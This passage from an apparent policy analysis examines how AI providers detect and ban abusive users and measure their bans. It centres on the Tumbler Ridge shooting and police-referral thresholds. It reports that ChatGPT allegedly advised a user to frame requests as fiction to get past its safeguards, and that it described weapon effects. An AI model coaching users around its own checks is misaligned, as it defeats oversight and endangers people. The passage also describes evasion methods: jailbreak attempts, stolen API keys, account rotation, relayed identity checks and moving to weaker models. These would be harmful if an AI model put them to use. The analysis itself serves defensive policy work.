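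Some of the cases above support the objection. The Malaysian platform presented itself as a tool against disinformation, and its operators sought a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success. OpenAI had a stake in the debate when it exposed the campaign about electricity prices, because the campaign criticised data centres, which the company depends on. OpenAI described the debate as legitimate and based its finding on the campaign's false identities, but a sceptical reader still has to trust the company's evidence.

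Providers could prohibit deception about who is speaking without restricting opinions. The accounts in the electricity campaign broke the rules by posing as Americans, and would have broken them whatever their message. This approach avoids most arguments about truth, but it creates a risk for dissidents, who often have good reason to hide their names. A fair rule has to distinguish using a pseudonym from pretending to be many people.

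Defenders of these safeguards also argue that a chatbot can't stay neutral by doing nothing. If someone asks why Ukraine bombed the monastery, the chatbot can accept the false premise, correct it or decline to answer, and the company has to decide which behaviour to train. They add that a refusal restricts speech less than a ban on publishing, because the user can still write the text without help. That argument gets weaker as more people use a few AI services to write.

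The objection is strongest where no authority can settle the question. A chatbot can firmly correct errors about the date of an election or the contents of a magazine, because these are easy to check. It can answer a question about the likely effects of a tax by setting out the evidence and saying who disagrees. Labeling AI-made pictures is an even milder measure, because it leaves the pictures in place and lets the audience judge them.

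Outsiders can also watch for bias. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors give a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political. Anyone with an account could run such a test, but only OpenAI could examine the account data behind the Burke Institute case.

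## Finding and blocking abusive users

Providers also close the accounts of scammers, hackers, weapons developers and people who keep trying to get past a filter. Unlike a blocked answer, a ban stops a user's harmless uses of the service as well as the harmful ones.

### What counts as abuse

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains most of the reasons a provider might ban someone. Many concern the harm a user is trying to do, such as designing weapons, breaking into computers without the owner's permission, writing phishing messages or forging identity documents. Others protect the safeguards. Users may not jailbreak the model without Anthropic's authorisation, spread one scheme over several accounts to avoid detection, come back under another account after a ban or lend an account to a banned person.

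Someone can break the policy without writing a harmful prompt, for example by paying with a stolen card, reselling access, or using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, such as China, Russia or Iran. The country rule is useful when the provider can't find out who a user is. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes someone in China who posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector and had Claude draft the specification for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic couldn't tie the account to a particular organisation, but banned it for the location and the weapons work. The rule also blocks people with harmless requests, such as a student in Tehran who wants help with calculus.

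Under the policy, a blocked answer doesn't count as a violation by itself. This matters because filters make mistakes and many people reword a request after a refusal. A long series of attempts is different because it shows intent. For example, one AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make it reveal its hidden reasoning.

Security work is harder to judge because a professional tester and a criminal may ask for the same program. Anthropic allows research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and lets security and life science professionals apply for adjusted safeguards. Apparent credentials can mislead, though. One attacker claimed to have earned bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

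### Cruelty toward the model

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has also prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", a rule it announced in October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the rule covers only extreme cases in which someone is repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes or model testing.

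*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) cites a post on X saying that Claude's ability to end an abusive conversation will remain the main response. Sood adds that the rule doesn't mention bans. However, Anthropic could still ban a user, because the policy's general terms let it suspend or terminate access for any suspected violation.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, objects to the idea of protecting a model's welfare. His *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), published three weeks before the rule, is about how Anthropic trains Claude using a document called a constitution, which describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Suleyman argues that Claude then repeats this uncertainty to users and developers, who mistake it for evidence of an inner life. He thinks consciousness is probably limited to living things. He worries most about control,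 because a system that has learned to think it may have rights could act as if it were entitled to them. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that when a podcast host later asked whether Microsoft would take a similar approach to Anthropic's, Suleyman answered, "No. Not while I'm around."

Suleyman is right that Claude's statements about itself are poor evidence after such training. But that doesn't show that Claude has no experiences, and he concedes that the science of consciousness isn't settled. Anthropic argues that the possibility that Claude has experiences is serious enough to justify some caution. The control objection is also weaker against a rule for users than against a training method, since a provider could forbid cruelty without teaching the model anything about its welfare. Anthropic's version doesn't completely separate the rule from the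 training, because Claude has to recognise abuse to end the conversation.

### From a flag to a ban

A careful provider would handle most cases in this order:

1. Collect the flags. On Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), they come from classifiers, matches with known child abuse images, and reports by users. Several classifiers can check the same conversation for different harms.
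2. Combine the flags by account, with their dates, their severity and the total number of messages. If someone presses "regenerate" five times on one prompt, the five flags are really one event.
3. Look for linked accounts, which may share a payment card, a device or long passages of identical instructions.
4. Send serious and doubtful cases to a person, who should see the conversation around each flag as well as the flagged line.
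5. Choose a response, such as a warning, a rate limit (a cap on how many requests the account can send), a suspension or a ban.
6. Notify the user.
7. Hear an appeal.

The evidence a provider needs before restricting an account should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. A one-day rate limit does little harm, so strong suspicion may be enough. A ban can deprive a small business of a tool it depends on, so it should require stronger evidence. In an emergency, such as a hack in progress, the provider can suspend the account first and review it afterwards. Telling the police is a separate decision, although Anthropic's policy commits the company to reporting any child sexual abuse material it detects.

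A ban notice should name the rule and the dates of the conduct, because an innocent user can't respond to a bare "you violated our policies." It shouldn't reveal which signal exposed the account, because a scammer would avoid triggering it next time. The appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and can read the same evidence. Users should be able to download their harmless work while they wait, since they could otherwise lose months of it to a mistaken ban.

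### Two accounts with twelve flags

Suppose two accounts each receive 12 flags for fraud in a month. One belongs to a novelist whose villain seduces lonely people online and takes their savings, and the other to a professional scammer who does the same. Both have asked for messages like "My darling, I only need $2,000 to release the inheritance," so no classifier could tell them apart from such a message alone.

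| | Novelist | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent in the month | 400 | 1,500 |
| Text around the flags | Chapters, notes on pacing, scenes from the victim's side | Replies from real people, pasted in for translation |
| Targets | One invented widow | 23 people, with different names and sums |
| Pictures requested | A book cover | A passport, a trading screen showing large profits |
| After a refusal | Explains the scene or cuts it | Calls the victim a "client" and tries again |
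| Linked accounts | None | Three banned accounts that used the same payment card |

The share of messages flagged is misleading here, since it is higher for the novelist (3%) than for the fraudster (0.8%), most of whose messages are translations of harmless small talk. Everything else in the table helps identify the fraudster.

The fraudster resembles the users in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which describes a network that probably operated from Cambodia. Its members used ChatGPT to translate conversations with their targets and to forge passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading page. OpenAI divides such scams into the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). A scammer in a story goes through the same stages, so a reviewer should look for signs that real people are replying to the messages.

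A provider can put rough numbers on this. It starts with the odds that an account with these flags is abusive, and multiplies them for each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (share of abusive accounts with the evidence / share of other accounts with it)

Suppose 1 in 10 accounts with 12 fraud flags belongs to a fraudster, which gives odds of 1 to 9. If 20% of the fraudsters' accounts share a card with a banned account, compared with 0.5% of the others, finding such a card multiplies the odds by 40 and raises the probability of fraud to 82%. If 60% of the fraudsters paste in replies from several strangers, compared with 2% of the others, finding those replies as well multiplies the odds by another 30 and raises the probability to over 99%. For the novelist, who shows neither sign, the probability of fraud falls from 10% to about 3.5%.

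The multiplication works only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Two accounts may share a card and a home address because they belong to a married couple, and counting the two matches separately would make the couple look far more suspicious than they are. The calculation also can't replace reading. A fraudster can easily say "It's for my novel", and the best check is whether the novel exists. But to find out, an employee has to read an unpublished manuscript, which is a real intrusion on a person who has done nothing wrong.

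### Why an account is not a person

A banned user can often open another account. An Iranian developer of surveillance software used free Claude accounts registered under 16 separate organisations. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of running a much larger scheme, in which it collected Claude's answers to train its own models. The operators had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

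This makes mistakes in linking accounts more harmful. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. In its weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people involved, so the team could not move the drone project to one of the other eight. But if one of the links had been wrong, an unrelated programmer would have lost an account with nothing harmful in it. A shared network address is weak evidence of a link, because everyone in an office or a university may use the same one.

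Many people's requests can also come through one account. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. If one of them had asked for malware, the flag would have appeared on one of these fraudulent accounts, which the customer did not know about.

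The person using an abusive account may also be a victim. In the Cambodian network, OpenAI found records of workers' debts and fines, along with conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts. Criminal groups in the region are known to trap people in scam compounds and force them to work. Banning the account still protects the people being targeted.

Stolen access keys cause a different problem. A business that uses a model through an API identifies itself with a key, a secret string of characters, and anyone with the key can send requests at the owner's expense. Anthropic describes an attacker, suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used one stolen key for about three weeks and in that time broke into a French retail chain and probed another company's identity platform. The key came from a customer's systems, and Anthropic says its own systems were not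 breached.

Another attacker, who targeted European political parties, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The attacker wrote a program that searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys, tested them, and rotated between those that worked. Each owner's legitimate requests helped hide the malicious ones.

Banning the owner of a stolen API key would punish the victim. The provider should cancel the key, warn the owner and help to replace it. It can look for signs of theft, such as a sudden change in subject, hours of use or location. For example, a key for a hotel's booking assistant might suddenly be used to scan government networks at 3 a.m. Theft is harder to detect when attackers rotate between stolen keys, because each key carries only part of the unusual traffic.

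A banned user can also switch to a competitor or to a weaker model from the same company. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because its safeguards got in the way, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. A provider that protects only its newest model may therefore move the abuse to an older one. Another user, who was developing software for jamming radar, also ran a separate model on an internal network.

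### Identity checks and shared signals

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs that they are reselling access or working from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Such checks make it harder to open many new accounts, because convincing identities are much harder to get than email addresses. They also help a provider recognise someone it has already banned.

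Criminals can get around identity checks. Anthropic described one group that automated account creation on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, including parts of the identity check. The group also built fake verification pages that passed a victim's details to the real service. The victim completed a genuine check, and the group took over the verified session. The same trick could work against an AI company. An identity check also can't establish what a user intends to do, and the fraudster in the example above may have a valid passport.

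Identity checks carry an unusually high privacy risk when used for chatbots. People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and a leak that connected those conversations to passports would be worse than a leak of either alone. A provider can reduce the risk by having another company do the check, keeping only the result and deleting the documents. Checks also exclude people who have no accepted document, whose papers show a former name, or who have good reason to fear being identified. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users, but it may disproportionately affect those who use VPNs for privacy.

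Companies can also share what they know. A messaging service can learn about a scam from the people who receive it, while an AI company has the drafts and forged documents. OpenAI found the Cambodian network through a lead from WhatsApp, then passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic similarly shared information about a network of fraudulent dating apps that used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for other tasks.

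Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels the novelist a fraudster and three others copy the decision, she loses access to four services and may not know where the error began. A company should treat a shared signal as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Sharing the address of a scam website is also safer than sharing a customer's phone number. Replacing the number with a hash doesn't protect it much, because a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and find the match.

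### Consumer apps, business customers and services without logs

In its own app, a provider has users' sign-in details, payment records and usually their conversations, so it can carry out every step from the first flag to the appeal.

Anthropic's usage policy also applies to people who use Claude through another company's product. The optional user identifiers described earlier make abusive users of these products much easier to find and block. Suppose one of a deployer's 10,000 users is running a scam, and the provider flags 12 of that user's requests. If the deployer sends an identifier with each request, the provider can see that all 12 flags came from one user. It can then block that identifier and ask the deployer to look up the person and close the account. Without identifiers, the 12 flags are scattered through the traffic of 10,000 people and may look like ordinary false positives.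 If the provider does become suspicious, it can ask the deployer to investigate, slow down the whole product, or cut it off.

The deployer is also better placed to hear an appeal, because it knows its customer and the product's purpose. A contract should specify who must act, how quickly, and who responds to the user. This arrangement depends on an honest deployer. In the dating app case, the deployer itself was running the fraud, and such a company could invent a new identifier for every request. The provider then has to judge the business as a whole, including who owns it and what its product does.

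A service that keeps no logs can still run filters during a conversation, block individual answers, and count flags without storing any text. But in the example above, the novelist and the fraudster would each have 12 flags, and the service would have no record of the conversations to tell them apart. If it keeps billing records, the payment card might still link the fraudster to banned accounts. An appeal would be just as difficult, since neither the reviewer nor the user could check what had triggered the flags unless the user had kept a copy of the conversation.

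Such a service could limit itself to blocking answers and imposing short rate limits, which do little harm when they are mistaken. If it wants to ban people, it could keep only flagged exchanges, for a few weeks, and tell users about this. A reviewer could then read those exchanges before a ban, but would not see the harmless-looking messages that often reveal a scam.

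## Checking whether blocking works, and when to tell the police

Suppose a scammer opens 50 accounts in a month and the provider closes each one within a day. The provider can report 50 bans, but the scammer may not have lost a day of work. The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the provider prevented.

The number of blocked accounts can rise because abuse has increased, detection has improved, banned users keep coming back, or a lower threshold is catching more innocent people. It can fall for a good reason, such as a new sign-up check that stops scammers from opening accounts.

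### Better measures than the number of bans

A more useful figure is how much abuse came from an account before the provider stopped it. On two hypothetical services, every scam account sends 40 messages a day until the provider closes it.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned in a month | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Average time from first scam message to ban | 10 days | 1 day |
| Scam messages sent before the bans | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

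Service A has five times as many bans, but its scammers sent 50 times as many messages. The table covers only the accounts each service caught, so Service B isn't necessarily better. To find out what it missed, each service would have to review a random sample of accounts it never flagged.

The time to a ban should run from the first violation. If it runs from the first flag, a scammer who went undetected for a month can seem to have been banned instantly. An average or median can also hide the worst cases. If 900 of 1,000 abusive accounts last an hour and the other 100 last 90 days, the median is one hour, although those 100 accounts make up more than 99% of the total time. Accounts that are still running aren't counted, so a provider that stopped finding its longest-running abusers would seem to be banning accounts faster.

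Published medians also need careful reading because they may not reflect how many reports each subcategory received. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the median time for a category is the median of its subcategories' medians, unweighted by the number of reports. Three subcategories with medians of 0, 2 and 200 hours would give a category median of 2 hours, even if nearly all the reports were in the slowest one.

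The share of banned users who return is harder to measure, because a provider can count only the returning users it recognises. Poor detection therefore makes the figure look better. A provider can estimate how many it misses by having testers get banned and then try to open new accounts. If it catches 60 of 100 such attempts and found 3,000 real returning users in the same period, the true number is probably nearer 5,000. It could be higher if real abusers try harder than the testers to avoid detection.

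To measure wrongful bans, the provider can draw a random sample of bans and ask people who took no part in the original decisions to review it. If they find 20 mistakes in 2,000 bans, the estimated error rate is 1%, and the true rate probably lies between about 0.6% and 1.5%. The provider should sample accounts run by software separately from those run by individuals, because a combined rate can hide frequent mistakes against individuals. If 90% of bans fall on accounts run by software, with almost no mistakes, and 8% of the bans on individuals are wrong, the overall error rate is still only about 0.8%.

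Appeals provide information that a sample can't, such as how long wrongly blocked users wait to regain access. Even users who win their appeals lose access while they wait, so the provider should report how long the slowest appeals take as well as the typical ones. It should also report the share of appeals that succeed under each rule, since a high share suggests that the rule or its classifier is faulty.

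### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. The earliest comparable figures, from Anthropic (2025), cover the second half of 2024.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
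| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and appeals rose almost as much, but reversals rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show why reversals rose faster. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising mistakes. A single batch of faulty bans, later reversed, could also have produced much of the increase.

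Anthropic reversed 0.37% of its bans in the first half of 2026. That would be the rate of wrongful bans only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and Anthropic had decided every appeal correctly. A wrongly banned user who had tried the free version only twice might switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

The 10.6% figure has the opposite problem, because it covers only people who appealed. Those who think they did nothing wrong have the most reason to appeal, while someone running 5,000 fake accounts can open more. If the users who didn't appeal had been innocent as often, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, nearly 30 times the number it restored. Neither number is a firm limit, since reviewers can reject a valid appeal or restore a scammer's account. Some appeals also concern bans from the previous period, which matters more when the totals are growing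 this fast.

The total also includes bans for reasons other than abuse. Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy, but in January 2026 it also listed breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on supported countries (Anthropic, 2026). A student banned for using the service from Tehran to get help with calculus would count the same as someone banned for designing a weapon. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown by rule, so no outsider can tell how much of the eightfold rise involved dangerous conduct.

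Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material are easier to interpret because the company now breaks them down by how it found the material. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects them. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which finds known images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. A year earlier, when Anthropic described only hash matching, it reported 613 pieces of content. Part of the increase therefore reflects better detection. The unit also changed from pieces of content to reports, so the totals aren't strictly comparable.

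### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's number. The two companies have different numbers of users, different products and different detection systems, so the ratio doesn't measure how dangerous ChatGPT is. The page gives no totals for bans, appeals or referrals to the police. It lists 28 emergency requests, but these were government agencies asking OpenAI for data.

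In the enforcement figures in its EU report, OpenAI classifies warnings as suspensions, so users who were only warned are grouped with those who lost access. If OpenAI removes an item and also closes the account behind it, it counts two actions. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's bans, which are counts of accounts closed worldwide rather than actions in Europe.

Users can appeal by email or through OpenAI's support service, according to the company's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). OpenAI says it "may" notify them of its reasons and "may" reassess the decision. Without figures, outsiders can't tell how often it does either.

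### The ban before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

For a few banned accounts, the provider also has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025, when its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the user had written at length about scenarios involving gun violence, and that employees debated whether to notify the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

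On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) reported 27 wounded.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. It discovered the attacker's second account only because her name became public and it could search for her. Its system for recognising banned users had missed the account, so the ban had failed on one of the measures above. OpenAI gave that account to the police as well.

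On 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister. In the letter, O’Leary (2026) explained that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning from what they could see in June, and set out several changes:

- Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.
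- OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct more users in distress to helplines in their own country or region.
- OpenAI would improve its detection of banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

O'Leary added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police. The company had begun refining those criteria "several months ago", which means before the attack. The letter doesn't mention OpenAI reviewing accounts it had banned under the old criteria. When a provider loosens its referral criteria, it should also apply the new ones to recent borderline cases. This need not take long if reviewers keep a list of the cases they considered referring.

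OpenAI's public wording also became firmer. In August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's April 2026 policy says that it does notify the police of an imminent and credible risk, after an investigation that uses structured criteria. Both versions use the word "imminent", which is a poor fit for a case in which the attack came eight months after the ban.

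OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### The lawsuits

The mother of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit on 9 March in British Columbia, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The families of seven victims sued in California in April. Thirty people who were at the school during the attack, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September.

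The plaintiffs and OpenAI agree that the company flagged, reviewed and banned the account without telling the police, but they disagree about who made that decision and why. The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors had played a part, and said that the investigators and the legal department both report to him.

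Later that month, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argued that courts in British Columbia should hear them, because the witnesses and records are there and the cases involve local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

The province itself sued in California on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but nobody knows what the police would have done with a call in June 2025, or whether it would still have made a difference the following February. A lawyer's commentary, *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (2026), describes the province's legal theory as new and the obstacles to winning as real.

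### What emerged about the chats

For months, the public knew that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations had alarmed OpenAI's staff, but not what was in them. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

Mother Jones published some of the exchanges in late September. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), the magazine found that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised the user to present her requests as fiction to get past its safeguards. This advice is especially serious for filter designers because reviewers already struggle to tell a novelist from someone pretending to be one, and ChatGPT had apparently suggested the pretence.

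The Canadian government said the reporting raised "serious questions" about OpenAI and pointed to Bill C-34, its proposed digital safety law. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report alleging that the chatbot had helped with assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories.

EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge allowed most of the chats to become public, with specific guidance on weapons and explosives blacked out. Five days later, the husband of the murdered educational assistant filed an amended complaint. It alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the first account, and that ChatGPT sent its last message on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled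 "School Shooting Timing". CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that the filings describe dozens of exchanges in which the attacker played out a school shooting.

OpenAI said in a motion on 6 December that the model had declined more than 1,800 prompts and had urged the user to seek professional help in over 500 messages. By its count, more than 10,000 messages mentioned neither the school nor any of the plaintiffs. OpenAI also denied that Altman had been involved in the referral decision or that the company had been protecting its valuation. The court has not ruled on liability and will hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

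Like a count of bans, the number of refusals OpenAI reported doesn't show how many harmful requests the model answered, or what it said. Such a high number also suggests that the user kept trying. If many of the refusals came from the second account, OpenAI had a strong reason to review it even without knowing who owned it. The lack of a named school helps explain why reviewers thought the case fell short of the old threshold, but OpenAI no longer requires a stated target.

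### The arithmetic of rare attacks

A fair judgment of the threshold has to consider all the accounts whose owners had written about violence, not just the June 2025 account, which stands out in hindsight because its owner became a killer. We don't know how many of these accounts there were, but most of their owners probably never hurt anyone.

MobileSyrup (2026) reports that Kwon said more than one billion people use OpenAI's tools. Suppose that 50 out of a billion users will carry out a serious attack in a given year after discussing it with the chatbot, and that classifiers and reviewers together flag 40 of them, but also wrongly flag one in 100,000 other users. Even with this very low error rate, the police would receive about 10,000 reports about people who were not going to attack anyone, or 250 for each future attacker reported. For half of the reports to be right, the error rate would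 have to be one in 25 million.

The threshold for referring users to the police applies only to accounts that reviewers have already read and found alarming. Suppose there are 10,000 of these in a year, and 40 belong to future attackers. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer only users who have discussed a target, means and timing, while a flexible rule lets them refer users on less evidence.

| | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
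|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 10 | 30 |
| Future attackers not referred | 30 | 10 |
| Other people referred | 90 | 3,000 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 10% | 1% |

The flexible rule adds 2,930 referrals, and 20 of them concern future attackers, or about 1 in 147. Whether those extra referrals are worth making depends on what happens next. Let *p* be the chance that a referred user will attack, *s* the chance that the police then prevent it, *A* the harm an attack does, and *R* the harm a mistaken referral does. A referral does more good than harm on average if:

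*p* × *s* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

With *p* at 1 in 147 and *s* at one in four, an attack has to be at least about 580 times as bad as a mistaken referral. A school shooting is surely more than 580 times as bad as a short, calm conversation with a police officer at the front door. But if one mistaken visit in a thousand ended with the police killing a frightened person, the extra referrals would cause about three deaths a year while preventing five attacks. That would make the case for the flexible rule much weaker, especially if many of the attacks would have killed no one.

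The value of *s* can also fall as the number of referrals rises. A police force can properly investigate one report a month, but if it receives ten a day, it may send a form letter or do nothing.

### The case for earlier referral

People rarely give a chatbot a complete plan, so a rule that requires a target, a method and a date will miss many attackers. OpenAI accepted this when it changed its criteria.

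The police can also check facts that a provider can't, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether a school has reported threats. Suppose a provider estimates that a user has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, and the police find a record that is 20 times as common among attackers as among other people who write such messages. The chance rises to about 17%. This is a good reason to set the threshold for telling the police lower than the threshold for police action, provided the police check before they act.

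When a company bans a user without telling the police, the user learns that the company has noticed, and the company may lose track of the user unless it recognises their next account. In Tumbler Ridge, the provider that held the worrying conversations had closed the first account but didn't know about the second, and the police knew about neither.

Referring users to the police can work. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who repeatedly entered detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he was arrested. Because he had a specific victim and a detailed plan, the case supports making referrals more than it supports lowering the threshold for them. It is uncertain whether he would have carried out the plan.

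Companies also have an incentive not to report users, because a report invites awkward questions about what their product told the user. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are those who make money from them. Even if OpenAI's account of its decision is accurate, a clear duty to report would reduce some of that conflict of interest for its staff, though they would still have to judge which threats are credible.

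### The case against it

Many people were angry when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police, as Al-Sibai described for Futurism. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and under a broad referral policy a stranger may read those conversations and send them to the authorities. Someone could also have the police sent to another person's home by typing threats from that person's account, or from an account opened in that person's name.

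Luke Neilson, of a Canadian civil liberties group, argues in an Epoch Times article on Bill C-34 that a company facing large penalties will report doubtful cases to protect itself. The police might then receive private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. Neilson also expects people to avoid discussing terrorism, crime or mental illness, even for legitimate reasons. His point about penalties is convincing, because a company would be penalized for missing an attacker, while a false report would mostly harm the innocent user. The objection to scanning is a weaker argument against police referral alone, since providers already scan conversations to block answers and ban accounts.

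False alarms can harm young people most. Teenagers write violent stories, make tasteless jokes and say in anger that they want to kill a classmate. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so any rule broad enough to cover her account would probably also cover many teenagers who were never going to hurt anyone. A police visit can frighten a family, and if the school finds out, the student may be suspended or treated as dangerous for years.

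A referral policy can also discourage people from looking for help. Someone who has frightening thoughts about hurting others may confide in a chatbot first, and a good answer can direct that person to a doctor or a helpline. If the message might be reported to the police, the person may say nothing, or switch to an open-weight model that no one monitors. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. But the risk of self-harm can't always be separated from the risk to others, because some attackers, including the one in Tumbler Ridge, also kill themselves.

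### Responses short of a police report

A provider can contact someone other than the police. OpenAI says that in some sensitive cases it may contact others who are "best positioned to help". For a teenager, that might be a parent, unless the conversation suggests that the parent is the danger. For someone who is in distress but has no plan or weapon, a local crisis team is often a better choice than armed officers. This approach takes longer to set up, because the provider needs a suitable contact in each place where it has users.

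When the provider contacts the police, it can send only the messages that contain the threat, a few pages of context and the account details. That is usually enough for a first assessment, and the police can seek a court order for the rest. The report should also state what the reviewers don't know, such as whether the user owns a gun or whether the messages are fiction. A note such as "possible fiction, no target named" makes officers less likely to arrive expecting a gunman.

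If reviewers decide against a referral, they should record why and set a date to reconsider. They should also give the person's possible return higher priority than an ordinary spammer's. A new account with the same device or the same violent scenarios would then go straight to someone who can see the earlier file. Two borderline cases together may justify a referral even if neither did alone.

Referrals, like bans, need their own measures. A provider could publish how many accounts its reviewers considered for referral, how many they referred, and how long each step took. The police would have to supply the rest, such as how many reports they found credible and how many visits ended in injury or arrest. Attackers the provider missed are the hardest to count. It can search its records when the police name a suspect, as OpenAI did in February 2026, but only if it has kept them and the person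 used a traceable account.

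## China's standard and its pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical pass marks for generative AI services offered to the public. A model must refuse nearly all of a set of forbidden questions and answer nearly all of a set of permitted ones. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

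### A recommended standard and a compulsory filing

The "T" in *GB/T 45654-2025* means that the standard is recommended, and a catalogue entry classes it as "National Standard (Recommended)". The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory.

A company that wants to launch a public chatbot has less choice than that label implies. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that China's 2023 Interim Measures require a filing or registration for any generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to its introduction, the standard supports this filing process. All AI models operating in China must pass the refusal test, according to 9to5Mac's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

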